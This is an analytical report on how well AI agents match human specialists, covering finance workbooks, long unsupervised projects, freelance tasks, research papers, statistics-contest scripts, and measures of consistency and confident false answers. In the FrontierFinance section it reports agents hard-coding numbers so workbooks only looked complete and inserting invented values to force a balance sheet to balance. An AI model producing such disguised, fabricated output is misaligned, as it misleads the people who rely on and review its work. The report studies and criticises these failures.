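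OpenAI also used different harnesses to compare Claude and GPT-5. It ran Claude through Anthropic's own app, to give it access to a new feature for creating files, and ran its own models with web search and a code tool. Jobs that call for plain text also tend to come from different occupations than jobs that call for slides, so some of the variation between formats may be due to occupation.

### Financial workbooks in FrontierFinance

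*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses longer tasks from a single field, and people marked the results with a rubric. Each of the 25 tasks requires a large spreadsheet that projects a company's finances. Bankers call this spreadsheet a financial model, but this report uses "workbook" to avoid confusion with language models.

In one task, a private equity firm is considering whether to buy the games company Electronic Arts for $210 a share. The agent must find the company's accounts in its official filings, forecast five years of results, work out how the buyer would repay its loans, and test how the return changes with the price. It must also prepare slides that recommend whether to make an offer. The instructions even specify the text colour for each type of spreadsheet cell.

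The rubrics have up to 140 criteria and deduct more marks for errors that take longer to fix. Finance professionals with two to five years of experience completed ten of the tasks. Krumdick and colleagues don't report the professionals' degrees, but on experience alone the group is a much closer match for a master's-level specialist than GDPval's professionals. The finance professionals had the same instructions as the agents, including the rubric. They worked unpaid and without their usual plug-ins, and both may have lowered their scores or slowed them down.

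| Ten tasks graded by people | Finance professionals | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Lowest and highest score | 67.6% to 88.6% | 49.2% to 80.6% | 35.3% to 76.1% |
| Average time | 18.3 hours | 0.97 hours | 0.71 hours |
| Workbooks that needed a full restart | 1 | 2 | 6 |

GPT-5.4 was six points behind the professionals on average and beat them on three of the ten tasks. One task, on the technology company Rackspace, accounts for nearly half of the total gap. Without it, the professionals would average 77.1% and GPT-5.4 73.3%. Each task had only one human attempt, so the results can't show whether GPT-5.4 was clearly worse than professionals of this kind or only slightly worse. The evidence against Claude Opus 4.6 is stronger, because its average was 15 points lower and graders thought six of its ten workbooks would be quicker to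 rebuild than to fix.

The restart count may be more useful to an employer than the average. A colleague can replace a doubtful growth rate in minutes, but a workbook with wrong links between its cells can take longer to fix than to rebuild. Both agents were good at finding and summarising information in filings but bad at turning it into a working spreadsheet. They often typed a fixed number where a formula belonged, so the workbook looked complete but didn't update when someone changed an assumption. One agent built about 88 hidden rows, some with white text on a white background, to imitate a feature the spreadsheet program already had. Other workbooks contained invented values inserted to make the balance sheet balance.

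The professionals' workbooks functioned properly, but some of their forecasts were simplistic, such as those that assumed a constant growth rate without giving a reason. This is roughly what one would expect from people early in their careers, who know the methods well but have less practice making judgements.

The comparison has one important flaw. A finance expert graded the professionals' workbooks, while a team of annotators with finance degrees, supervised by an analyst, graded the agents'. The annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.965 with the lead expert's, so they ranked the workbooks almost identically. But a correlation doesn't show whether one grader is consistently stricter. If the annotators had taken five points off every workbook, the correlation would have been just as high, and most of GPT-5.4's six-point deficit would have come from the grading.

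The difference in speed is too large for any such doubt. But the comparison leaves out the time someone would spend checking and repairing the workbook, and in GDPval too, the time saved shrinks once review and rework are counted. FrontierFinance also gives a reason to be cautious about GDPval's estimates of task length. An experienced banker expected the workbooks to take 12.5 hours on average, about a third less than they took, although some of the extra time came from following the rubric.

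Both agents are now several releases old. The six-point gap is small enough that newer models may have closed it, but only new human grading on the same tasks would show that.

### Rubric scores without a human baseline

*Xpertbench* covers many more fields, with 1,346 tasks from finance, law, education, healthcare, engineering, computer science and the humanities. In one task, an analyst at a credit rating agency has to compare the defence companies Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The analyst must find each company's sales and new orders for 2023, calculate the ratio between the two figures, and explain what the difference between the companies means for future revenue.

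Most rubrics have 15 to 40 criteria, each either met or not. Specialists weight each criterion from 1 to 10. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 66.2%, on a selection of 245 tasks, and GPT-5.4 scored 64.8%. Both models' scores varied widely by field, which a single rating such as "master's-level" doesn't show. GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% in finance but 42.8% in engineering and applied science, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.0% in the humanities and 49.6% in engineering and applied science.

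ByteDance calls the 66.2% a success rate, but it is a share of the available marks. One model could reach it by meeting two-thirds of the criteria on every task, and another by doing two-thirds of the tasks perfectly and failing the rest completely. A person would need to improve every piece of the first model's work. They could use most of the second model's work unchanged, but would need to find the failures.

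Xpertbench reports no human scores on its tasks, so its results don't establish that models still fall short of specialists, though ByteDance also takes them as evidence of this "expert-gap". The professionals in FrontierFinance could see the rubric and still lost almost a quarter of the marks. Specialists might do no better than 66% on Xpertbench, particularly since ByteDance selected tasks that were hard for models rather than tasks that separate good specialists from poor ones.

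ByteDance also used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to mark the answers. It gave Gemini the rubric and, as an example, a GPT-5 answer that specialists had already marked. When Gemini and the specialists chose between answers, they agreed 52 percentage points more often than they disagreed. If neither ever declined to choose, they agreed about 76% of the time.

In FrontierFinance, an automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, consistently scored the agents higher than people did. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% on all 25 tasks, while human graders gave the model 70.9% on ten. Giving the judge a detailed rubric raised its correlation with human scores from 0.20 to about 0.62, still far from the human graders' agreement with one another. Xpertbench's judge may be more accurate because it is given a marked example, but both benchmarks' scores would be more convincing if people did the final grading.

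The choice of tasks can matter even more than the grading. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that a benchmark should not choose occupations by their share of the economy, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where very capable models are worth most. Their benchmark covers eleven such fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%, which is consistent with the 84.9% on GDPval because the two benchmarks measure different work in different ways. GDPval is more relevant to an employer who needs sales forecasts, and GDPx to a chip designer.

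### Why preference and rubric grades can disagree

GPT-5.4 won or tied 83.0% of its comparisons on GDPval, but received 70.9% of the marks in FrontierFinance and 64.8% in Xpertbench. Different tasks explain some of the gap, though comparison and marking could also lead to different judgments of the same deliverable.

A preference compares two pieces of work, so a mediocre report can win if the professional's was poor. Rubrics score a report against a list of requirements, and a report can lose a third of the marks and still be better than anything a specialist would have written. In the Electronic Arts task, GPT-5.4 scored only 77.1% but still beat the professional, who scored 72.2%.

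The methods also treat serious flaws differently. Suppose a model writes a report on possible suppliers that meets 19 of 20 criteria but recommends a company that has gone bankrupt. If all the criteria have equal weight, the report scores 95%. A grader comparing it with a duller report that makes a sound recommendation would prefer the duller one. Rubric writers can reduce the problem by giving the most serious criteria more weight or by adding a condition that fails the whole deliverable. Krumdick and colleagues use such a condition for workbooks that take figures from the wrong financial year.

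Preference grading is weaker when flaws are hard to see. GDPval's graders spent an average of 109 minutes the first time they assessed a task, though the work had taken a professional most of a day. That is long enough to notice black squares or a missing section, but a grader could easily miss a wrong link among thousands of spreadsheet cells. If a rubric requires working formulas, the grader has to check for them.

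A preference also doesn't show how much worse the losing work was. Patwardhan and colleagues had other professionals review a sample of GPT-5's losses, and their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. In 23% of the ratings, the new grader thought the model's version was better. An employer could have used many of the deliverables that the win-or-tie rate counts as losses.

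Rubrics have the opposite limitation, because a grader gives no marks for a quality that isn't on the list, so an unexpected insight or an unusually clear explanation may earn nothing. Omissions are a greater danger. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, a client named Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It did not mention that she would lose the break if the sale was delayed past the end of August 2027, because she would no longer have lived there for two of the previous five years.

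The agent's answer about the two dates could be accurate but omit the deadline, and it would still get full marks under a rubric that covered only Anna's question. A tax specialist writing the rubric could add the deadline as a criterion, but only if they thought of it in advance. In a side-by-side comparison, the grader would have a good chance of noticing the omission if the human adviser had included the deadline. If the adviser had forgotten it too, the grader would have to know the rule and remember to apply it.

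## Long projects carried out without help

A typical GDPval task takes a professional several hours, and the request describes the deliverable. A long project can take weeks and produce many files that depend on one another. Whoever runs it has to divide the work into steps, use several specialist programs and notice when an approach isn't working.

Yiyou Sun and Xinyang Han, who helped develop a benchmark for such work, describe a manufacturing project in the talk transcript *Agents' Last Exam* (Snorkel AI, 2026). An engineer turns a flat blueprint of a plastic phone shell into a 3D model, simulates the moulding to predict where the shell might fail, and plans a collision-free path for the cutting tool. If the engineer misreads the thickness of one wall, the simulation tests the wrong shell and the machine then cuts it, so all the later files can be consistent with one another and still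 be wrong.

Small error rates therefore compound over many steps. Suppose a project has 30 steps, an agent gets each one right 97% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The agent then completes 0.97³⁰, or about 40%, of such projects. If it catches and repairs half its mistakes, it completes about 64%. Real mistakes are not independent and many are harmless, but the calculation shows why an agent that rarely errs on a single step can fail most long projects. Models also did worse on GDPval as tasks got longer, and the research group METR bases a measure called the time horizon on this effect.

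### How Agents' Last Exam works

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from projects that professionals had already completed. They started from the US government's list of occupations, left out those that are mainly physical, and sorted the rest into 55 fields in 13 industries. By their count, GDPval covers 16 of the 55 fields. More than 250 experts from academia and industry contributed.

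Each contributor submits a past project that took days or weeks, along with its input files, the software it needs, the expected deliverable and a way to score it. Reviewers screen the submission, and engineers turn it into a task that runs on a virtual machine. Other experts then check that the reference answer is correct and that the range of accepted answers is neither too narrow nor too wide.

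A task must reflect real practice, require substantial work and have a result that software can check. Applying a colour filter to a video is too small a task, but moving a running cheetah from one video into another qualifies because it involves tracking the animal, cutting it out, compositing it and matching the colours. Software cannot check the result of "Design an RPG game with monsters" because the task has no reference answer. If the task is instead to copy an existing game in a named program, software can compare the two games' maps and characters.

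The third condition makes grading much more reliable, but it also changes the task. Studios hire game designers largely to decide what would be fun, and copying a finished game doesn't require that decision.

The agent receives the task description and files, then works alone for up to five hours, operating programs through the screen or by typed commands. Only 4.3% of runs reached the time limit, so lack of time explains few of the failures. Grading programs then compare the output with a reference that the agent cannot see. A language model helps grade only a minority of tasks, such as those involving video clips, by answering narrow yes-or-no questions.

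The collection had 1,490 tasks at launch. Sun and colleagues published about a tenth of them, kept the rest private to limit contamination, and plan to rotate new tasks into the public set. They sorted the public tasks into three tiers:

- **Near-Term** has 59 tasks that current agents can partly complete.
- **Full-Spectrum** has 55 tasks and covers every field.
- **Last-Exam** has the hardest tasks, 35 of which appear in the launch results.

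### Pass rates since June 2026

At launch, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness had the highest pass rate, completing 39 of 149 tasks in full (26.2%). It passed 42.4% of tasks in the Near-Term tier, 20.0% in Full-Spectrum and 8.6% in Last-Exam.

Sun and colleagues emphasise a lower figure, an average pass rate of 2.6% on the hardest tier across 25 combinations of model and harness. Many of these combinations were weak, so the average reflects a typical agent of the time, not the best one. In the June talk, the developers said this average was below 1%, which doesn't match their published results.

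Later models did better. On Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra is second with 34.2%. Snorkel AI is a data company that helped fund the benchmark. Its *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has since replaced the public tasks with a revised set of 122.

| | Launch | Archived leaderboard | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tasks | 149 | 152 | 122 |
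| Best pass rate | 26.2% (GPT-5.5) | 38.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 47.5% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 26.2% | 26.6% | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | Not yet released | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Not yet released | 34.2% | 42.6% |

The first two columns use slightly different sets of tasks. Snorkel AI says the archived set has 147 tasks, but the percentages fit 152, which would mean Opus 5.5 passed 58. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored almost the same on both sets, which suggests that they are about equally difficult overall, so most of the 12-point rise in the best pass rate probably comes from the newer agents. Some of it could come from contamination, because the public tasks had been available since June.

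Switching to the revised set, version 1.1, raised Opus 5.5's score by five points and GPT-6 Astra's by eight, so the rise from 26.2% to 47.5% does not reflect progress by the models alone.

The hardest tier also changed, from 35 tasks at launch to 38 on the archived leaderboard. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed three of the original 35 but only one of the 38. Opus 5.5 passed six of the 38, or 15.8%. With so few tasks, one more success raises the rate by almost three percentage points.

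### Why the same runs give 38.2% and 63.2%

Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard also gives Opus 5.5 a partial score of 63.2%, which is its average mark across all tasks, including marks for incomplete work. A project that earns 90% of its marks counts as 90% in this average but as a failure in the pass rate.

The two figures together show how well the agent did on the tasks it failed. If *p* is the pass rate, *s* the partial score and *f* the average mark on failed tasks, then:

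*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

*f* = (0.632 − 0.382) / (1 − 0.382) ≈ 0.40

So Opus 5.5 got full marks on 58 tasks and averaged about 40% on the other 94. As with Xpertbench's scores, the average doesn't show how the marks were spread. The model could have scored about 40% on each of the 94, or nearly full marks on about 38 and zero on the other 56.

The grading makes some scores of zero likely, because many tasks have a condition that the work must meet to earn any marks. For example, a plan scores zero if the cutting tool would collide with something, however accurate the finished shape would be. Other tasks give marks for intermediate stages, such as downloading the right file.

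The two measures can rank agents differently. On the Near-Term tier at launch, GPT-5.5 passed 42.4% of tasks in Codex and 35.6% in ALE-Claw, a simpler harness that the benchmark's developers wrote. But it did more of the work correctly on average in ALE-Claw, with a partial score of 74.0% compared with 70.7% in Codex. Several other benchmarks of long computer tasks also report both measures, according to *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field.

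When an agent works unsupervised, the pass rate is more relevant than the partial score, because nobody will finish what the agent leaves undone. If someone will take over the draft, the partial score is a better guide to how much work remains, though it doesn't show where the faults are.

A model with a low pass rate may still be good value when attempts are cheap. Running Opus 5.5 on the whole archived set cost an estimated $1,340, or about $23 for each of the 58 tasks it passed. However, the benchmark uses hidden references to identify the passes, and an employer would have to pay someone to do that.

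### What goes wrong in the failed runs

Sun and colleagues classified the failed runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. In about three-quarters of them, the agent failed to understand the task or choose a suitable approach, rather than failing to carry it out. The researchers conclude that agents mainly lack knowledge of the field.

The models score high on GPQA but do worse on these projects because the exam tests textbook knowledge, while the projects also depend on knowing how a field's practitioners work, including which program they use and what a client expects the file to contain. The agents often wrote a quick script where a professional would have used the field's usual software.

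Some of this may be due to how agents access software. A program with windows and menus is the main tool in 34% of the public tasks, and the developers estimate that agents work about 50 times more slowly through a screen than by typed commands. Avoiding the screen can be sensible, since in some biology tasks agents ignored the 3D brain viewer, read the data files directly and passed.

The harness also affected the result. Opus 4.7 passed 14.1% of tasks in Claude Code but 21.5% in Cursor, another company's harness. The choice of model mattered about three times as much, so better software around an old model is unlikely to close most of the gap. Opus 4.7 is several releases old, and its successors may fail for other reasons.

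### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, published by Mazeika and colleagues in 2025, has about 250 projects from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. People judge whether an agent's work could replace the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

In the same year, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons on GDPval. The difference between the two figures is a reason not to treat either as the share of human work that agents could do. GDPval's tasks are mostly shorter and better specified than the Upwork projects, which were the ones clients happened to need.

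The 2.5% figure is for agents from 2025. Newer agents may do considerably better, but results from Agents' Last Exam can't show by how much, because that benchmark uses different projects and mostly automatic grading.

### Two research projects that the original authors rejected

Both benchmarks fix the goals before the agent starts, but in research, part of the work is finding out which goal is achievable. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this kind of work using two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. So the agents could not look up the findings, and the researchers, who had spent months on each question, could judge the results.

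Claude Opus 4.8 was given two questions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model have changed. For each question, Claude had $3,000 of credit for its own use, additional credit for experiments, a computer with web access and, in the end, six days.

The agents read the literature, rented and repaired computing equipment, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, and nine of the 11 who answered expected this to happen. It happened only once, because of a fault in the harness that the team repaired by hand. The team also helped by extending the deadline by a day and asking for a more readable rewrite.

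An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper received a 2 and the data paper a 1, both clear rejections.

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". He objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked the traits it studied, used little training data without justifying the choice, and relied on a measure that might be circular. Viet Nguyen's main objection to the other paper was that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which he called "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow, and neither paper made a substantial new contribution.

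The reviewers did think the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches, and they noted a few minor findings of interest. The problems began when those ideas failed. The agent on the data question rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and then settled on a negative result, with more than 100 hours left. The other agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five.

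A separate agent repeatedly reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance, often for the same reasons the human reviewers later gave. The agents writing the papers responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting over. They left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

Two papers are too few to establish a failure rate. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that had been the true chance for each paper, both would have failed about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could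 have affected how they designed the study and read the results.

The records of the runs are better evidence than the two verdicts because unspent money and extra pages do not depend on a reviewer's taste, and because both agents failed in similar ways. When the team repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, that agent also ran weak experiments and produced nothing new, though it found more realistic data. It made the opposite budgeting mistake and spent everything in just over two days. Newer models may plan better, and the team intends to test some.

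Writing a conference paper of this quality is doctoral work, and the agents were worst at changing their approach when their plans failed, an ability included in QAA's doctoral standard. A master's-level specialist working alone for six days would probably also have failed to produce an acceptable paper. But she would be expected to keep to a page limit, and she would normally have a supervisor to tell her on the first day that six quick failures were no reason to give up.

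No one knows whether such advice would have saved these papers, but a physicist has completed a paper with Claude by supervising it closely. Agents can finish some projects alone when the goal is clear. In an earlier experiment by the same group, Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app on its own.

### What a low pass rate implies about a specialist

With a pass rate of 38.2%, an employer who hands over projects like these should expect most of them to come back incomplete or wrong. The pass rate doesn't show that a specialist would do better, because none of these studies reports results for people working under the same rules.

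In Agents' Last Exam, a professional had completed each project before it became a task, so at least one person could do it. But that person had days or weeks rather than five hours, and did not have to match someone else's reference answer. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index worked for real clients. For the two research papers, the researchers had months and far more computing power than the agents had.

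As on Humanity's Last Exam, specialists would fail most tasks outside their own field. The Full-Spectrum tier has 55 tasks from 55 fields, so a specialist who could do only the task from her own field would pass less than 2% of them. Opus 5.5 passed 32.7%, so its breadth far exceeds any individual's.

Breadth matters less to an employer who needs an accountant, and an agent's average across fields is a poor guide to its performance in any one of them. At launch, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had partial scores of around 60% in computational mathematics and below 30% in visual media and education. Pass rates can also be low within a single field. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 spreadsheet tasks in finance, the best agent that Snorkel AI lists passes 15.8%.

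People might also have low pass rates on such tests. If FrontierFinance had counted only full marks, the finance professionals would have passed none of their ten tasks, though most of their workbooks were usable. The agents' 38.2% on Agents' Last Exam could be far below the human rate or fairly close to it. To find out, someone would have to give the tasks to a second specialist from each field and grade the work with the same programs.

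## Consistency and the size of errors

A pass rate measures how many different projects an agent completes, but not whether the agent would complete the same project again or how much harm a failed attempt could do.

A model can be unreliable, meaning inconsistent on the same task, even when its average quality is high, as with the law firm's memos that cited a repealed statute. Reliability doesn't measure how serious the worst error is. Suppose a model's monthly sales report is unusable one month in six. The bad report might lack half its charts, which someone would notice at once, or it might give revenue in the wrong currency and lead the company to order far too much stock.

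Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use "reliability" more broadly. Besides consistency, they include robustness (whether the agent can handle reworded instructions or a faulty tool) and predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results). They score harmful errors separately, because an average would hide the catastrophic damage done by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time.

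### Succeeding several times in a row

If a model succeeds at a job with probability *p*, and the result of one job has no effect on the next, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *pᵏ*. A model that gets 85% of jobs right completes five in a row only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). For a project of 100 steps that must all succeed, a 99% success rate per step gives a 37% chance of finishing (0.99¹⁰⁰). To finish 90% of such projects, the model would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

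The formula assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which is often false. A model might average 85% because it always succeeds at 85% of jobs and always fails at the rest. The chance that it succeeds at five different jobs picked at random is still 44%. But if the employer picks one job at random and repeats it five times, the chance of five successes is 85%, and a single trial of a job shows whether it is safe to hand over. If the model instead has an 85% chance on every job, one success at a job doesn't show that the model will succeed at it every time.

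Errors can also have a common cause. If a model misreads the client's accounting year, it may get all five reports wrong, so five successes and five failures are both more likely than the formula implies.

The risk of failure may also change during a long task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that it stays constant, which would give each agent a half-life. He has since concluded that the risk probably falls as the task goes on, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). METR's 80% time horizons (the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time) also fit a falling risk better. A constant risk implies that they should be about a third of the 50% horizons, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts them at a quarter to a sixth.

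But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 20%. The average risk at the first step is 10.5%. After ten steps, most attempts at the harder tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining attempts is about 3%, even though the risk within each task never changed. Researchers have to run the same tasks repeatedly to tell the two explanations apart.

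### Twenty attempts at a statistics contest

Perrett and colleagues had OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 attempt the 2016 data analysis contest twenty times and measured its consistency and the size of its errors. Entrants had to estimate the effect of a treatment on the people who received it, using data in which the treatment was not assigned at random. This is difficult because treated and untreated people differ from the start. For example, patients who take a drug are often sicker than those who don't, so a simple comparison can make a good drug look harmful.

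The organisers took 58 background variables from a real study, then simulated who received the treatment and what the outcomes were. This let them calculate the true effect in each of 7,700 datasets. Entrants worked from a written description without seeing the data, and had to submit one script that would analyse every dataset.

For each dataset, the organisers subtracted the true effect from the estimate and divided the result by the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much the outcome varies from person to person. They then combined the errors into a root mean squared error (RMSE):

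RMSE = √( (1/7,700) × Σ ((estimate − true effect) / standard deviation)² )

Statisticians commonly treat an effect of 0.8 standard deviations as large, so the typical error of a script with an RMSE of 0.8 is as big as a large effect.

| Result | Scripts | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to middle-ranked human entries | 8 | Ready-made package |
| Worse than the human entries, but not extreme | 4 | Weighting, written from scratch |
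| Extreme errors | 5 | Weighting, written from scratch |
| Failed to run | 3 | Weighting, written from scratch |

The five extreme scripts had RMSEs of about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion. Because the formula squares each error, a single dataset can account for nearly the whole figure. For example, a script with 7,699 perfect estimates and one error of about 19 trillion standard deviations would have an RMSE of about 219 billion. The RMSE therefore shows how large the worst scripts' errors could be, but not how many datasets had large errors.

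The extreme errors came from mistakes in weighting, a standard method that makes the untreated group resemble the treated one. A script estimates each person's probability of receiving the treatment, *e*, and gives each untreated person a weight of *e*/(1 − *e*), so people who resemble the treated group count more. The weight is 1 when *e* is 50%, 99 when *e* is 99%, and about a million when *e* is 99.9999%.

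The worst script applied these weights to the treated people, whose estimated probabilities tend to be highest. Neither it nor the second-worst script capped the probabilities. Three of the four weighting scripts that avoided extreme errors capped them at 99%, so no weight could exceed 99. Capping limited the error from a wrong formula but did not eliminate it, since the script with an RMSE of 3 had both a cap and a wrong formula.

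Other mistakes were just as basic. The instructions warned that the relationships in the data could be non-linear, but most of the weighting scripts used linear models. One script tried to subtract two lists of different lengths.

The eight better scripts called a package that implements causal forests, so the model didn't have to write the difficult part. However, their 95% intervals were wider than those of most human entries and still contained the true effect less often. No script used Bayesian Additive Regression Trees, which has repeatedly done best on this kind of problem, so Codex probably hadn't memorised the contest's results.

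Perrett and colleagues emphasise the spread of the scores. The standard deviation of the RMSE was 0.029 among the human entries and 58 billion among the model's. Two scripts account for almost all of the model's figure, so the number of failures is more informative. Eight of the model's 20 attempts either crashed or gave absurd answers. The rate of extreme errors, five in 20, is uncertain because such a small sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

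### Objections to the contest comparison

The human entrants were PhD-level statisticians, so falling short of the best entries doesn't show that Codex is below master's level. A master's-level statistician might have chosen the same ready-made package and finished in the middle too. The crashes and absurd estimates are stronger evidence against Codex, because an employer would expect a master's-level specialist to test a script on invented data before submitting it.

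Codex may not have had the chance to run and repair its code, since Perrett and colleagues describe no such step. A trial run could have revealed the three crashes, all of which involved categories missing from part of the data, and probably the largest errors. The results are therefore better evidence of the quality of first drafts than of what an agent that can run its code would deliver. Perrett and colleagues respond to the suggestion that people would catch such errors in practice by giving examples of people who didn't, including a leading law firm that cited invented cases in court filings.

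They also tested only one model with one prompt. They argue that only a statistician could write a better prompt, and that the test would then measure the statistician's expertise. This is right about advice such as "use causal forests", but less convincing about a general instruction to test the script first, which anyone could write once and reuse for every job.

The comparison of spreads is the weakest part. Each team chose a method it presumably knew well, had time to test it, and could have stayed out of the contest if it didn't work. The model's twenty attempts went through no such selection. Perrett and colleagues respond that the teams used a variety of methods and still got similar results. That is a fair point about specialists as a group, but nobody measured how much one team's results would vary if it started again twenty times.

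No newer model appears to have taken the same test. The closest study, *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues at Netflix, 2026), gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten datasets from the 2016 contest, kept the analysis plan fixed and varied the tools. With only a prompt and a small sample of the data, Claude's estimates were unrelated to the true effects. With Netflix's notebook, which runs tested statistical code, it recovered the true effect in nine of the ten datasets.

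Even when Claude could write and run its own analysis of disguised data from a real job-training study, its error was often larger than the effect it was trying to measure. These comparisons are limited evidence, because Netflix built the notebook that performed best and there were only ten datasets. But the results are consistent with those for the Codex scripts, which did much better when tested software handled the difficult method.

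### Repeated runs on other tasks

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in two benchmarks, one with 165 general assistant tasks and the other with 26 customer service cases. Over two years of releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability. Models often solved a task in some of the five runs but not all.

One measure of consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. The score is 0 when an agent succeeds half the time, and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails. For *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) asked GPT-4o university statistics questions 100 times each. On some of the harder questions, its answers were split about evenly between fully correct and failed, which is close to the lowest possible consistency. However, GPT-4o is now an old model.

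This measure separates consistency from skill, so an agent's score can fall even when it improves in a way an employer would value. If an agent goes from succeeding in none of five runs to succeeding in four, its score drops from 1 to 0.36. Newer agents may therefore be much more useful even though their measured reliability has risen only slightly.

Newer models broke the rules of the customer service tasks less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most models handled simulated technical faults well, but many did worse when given reworded instructions with the same meaning. Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness per benchmark, and a different harness might change these results.

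Unclear requests also cause inconsistency. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) trace repeated failures to randomness while the agent works, ambiguous instructions and changes in its approach. If a request has two reasonable readings, an agent may follow a different one each time. They recommend letting the agent ask for clarification, as a specialist would.

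A test with a more recent model found small differences between runs on most papers and large ones on a few. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes an agent that extracts published limits on dark matter from physics papers. The researchers ran it twice on 100 papers with Claude Fable 5 and could compare the results for 92. The typical paper's error changed by a factor of about 1.005 between runs. On seven papers it changed by a factor of at least 1.26, but seven are too few to have much effect on an average over all 92. In the two largest cases, the agent had made different choices about the physical scenario and how to rescale the numbers.

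### Confident false answers

A false answer does more harm when it comes with no sign of doubt. Most tests give zero marks for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* subtracts marks for wrong answers. The original version has 6,000 factual questions from six broad areas, including law, health and business. A language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources.

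The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so a model neither gains nor loses points by declining to answer. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give an incorrect answer than a correct one, according to Artificial Analysis (2025).

Artificial Analysis reported that, by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. Its net score of 43 implies that it gave wrong answers to about 24% of the questions, or nearly three-quarters of those it didn't get right. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was outside the top three, so it was at most 65%, which means the model gave wrong answers to at most 21% of the questions.

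Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* has since dropped the saturated questions, so its scores are not comparable with Astra's 44. Gemini 4 Carbon leads this version with 54. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a false answer, and Carbon's is 11%. The two figures imply that Carbon answers about 59% of questions correctly and 5% falsely. Fable 5.1 answers 68% correctly and about 22% falsely. An employer who can't check every fact might prefer Carbon, although it answers fewer questions correctly.

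OpenAI's own hallucination rate is a different measure. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed the rate for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. Astra is clearly better than its predecessor in both sets of figures, but by different amounts.

If a model's confidence were lower on answers that were likely to be wrong, people could use it to decide which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that average confidence is closer to the actual success rate in recent models than in earlier ones. On the general assistant tasks, however, recent models' confidence was no better at distinguishing successes from failures. For example, if a model gives 80% confidence for every answer and is right 80% of the time, its average confidence is accurate but doesn't help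 anyone find the wrong answers.

### How much human specialists vary

Specialists also disagree with one another, sometimes more than models do. The economist Serafin Grundl compared three AI agents with 146 human research teams. All of them used the same data to estimate how DACA, an American immigration programme, affected full-time employment. They could choose their methods almost freely in the first of three tasks and had less freedom in the later ones, according to RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026).

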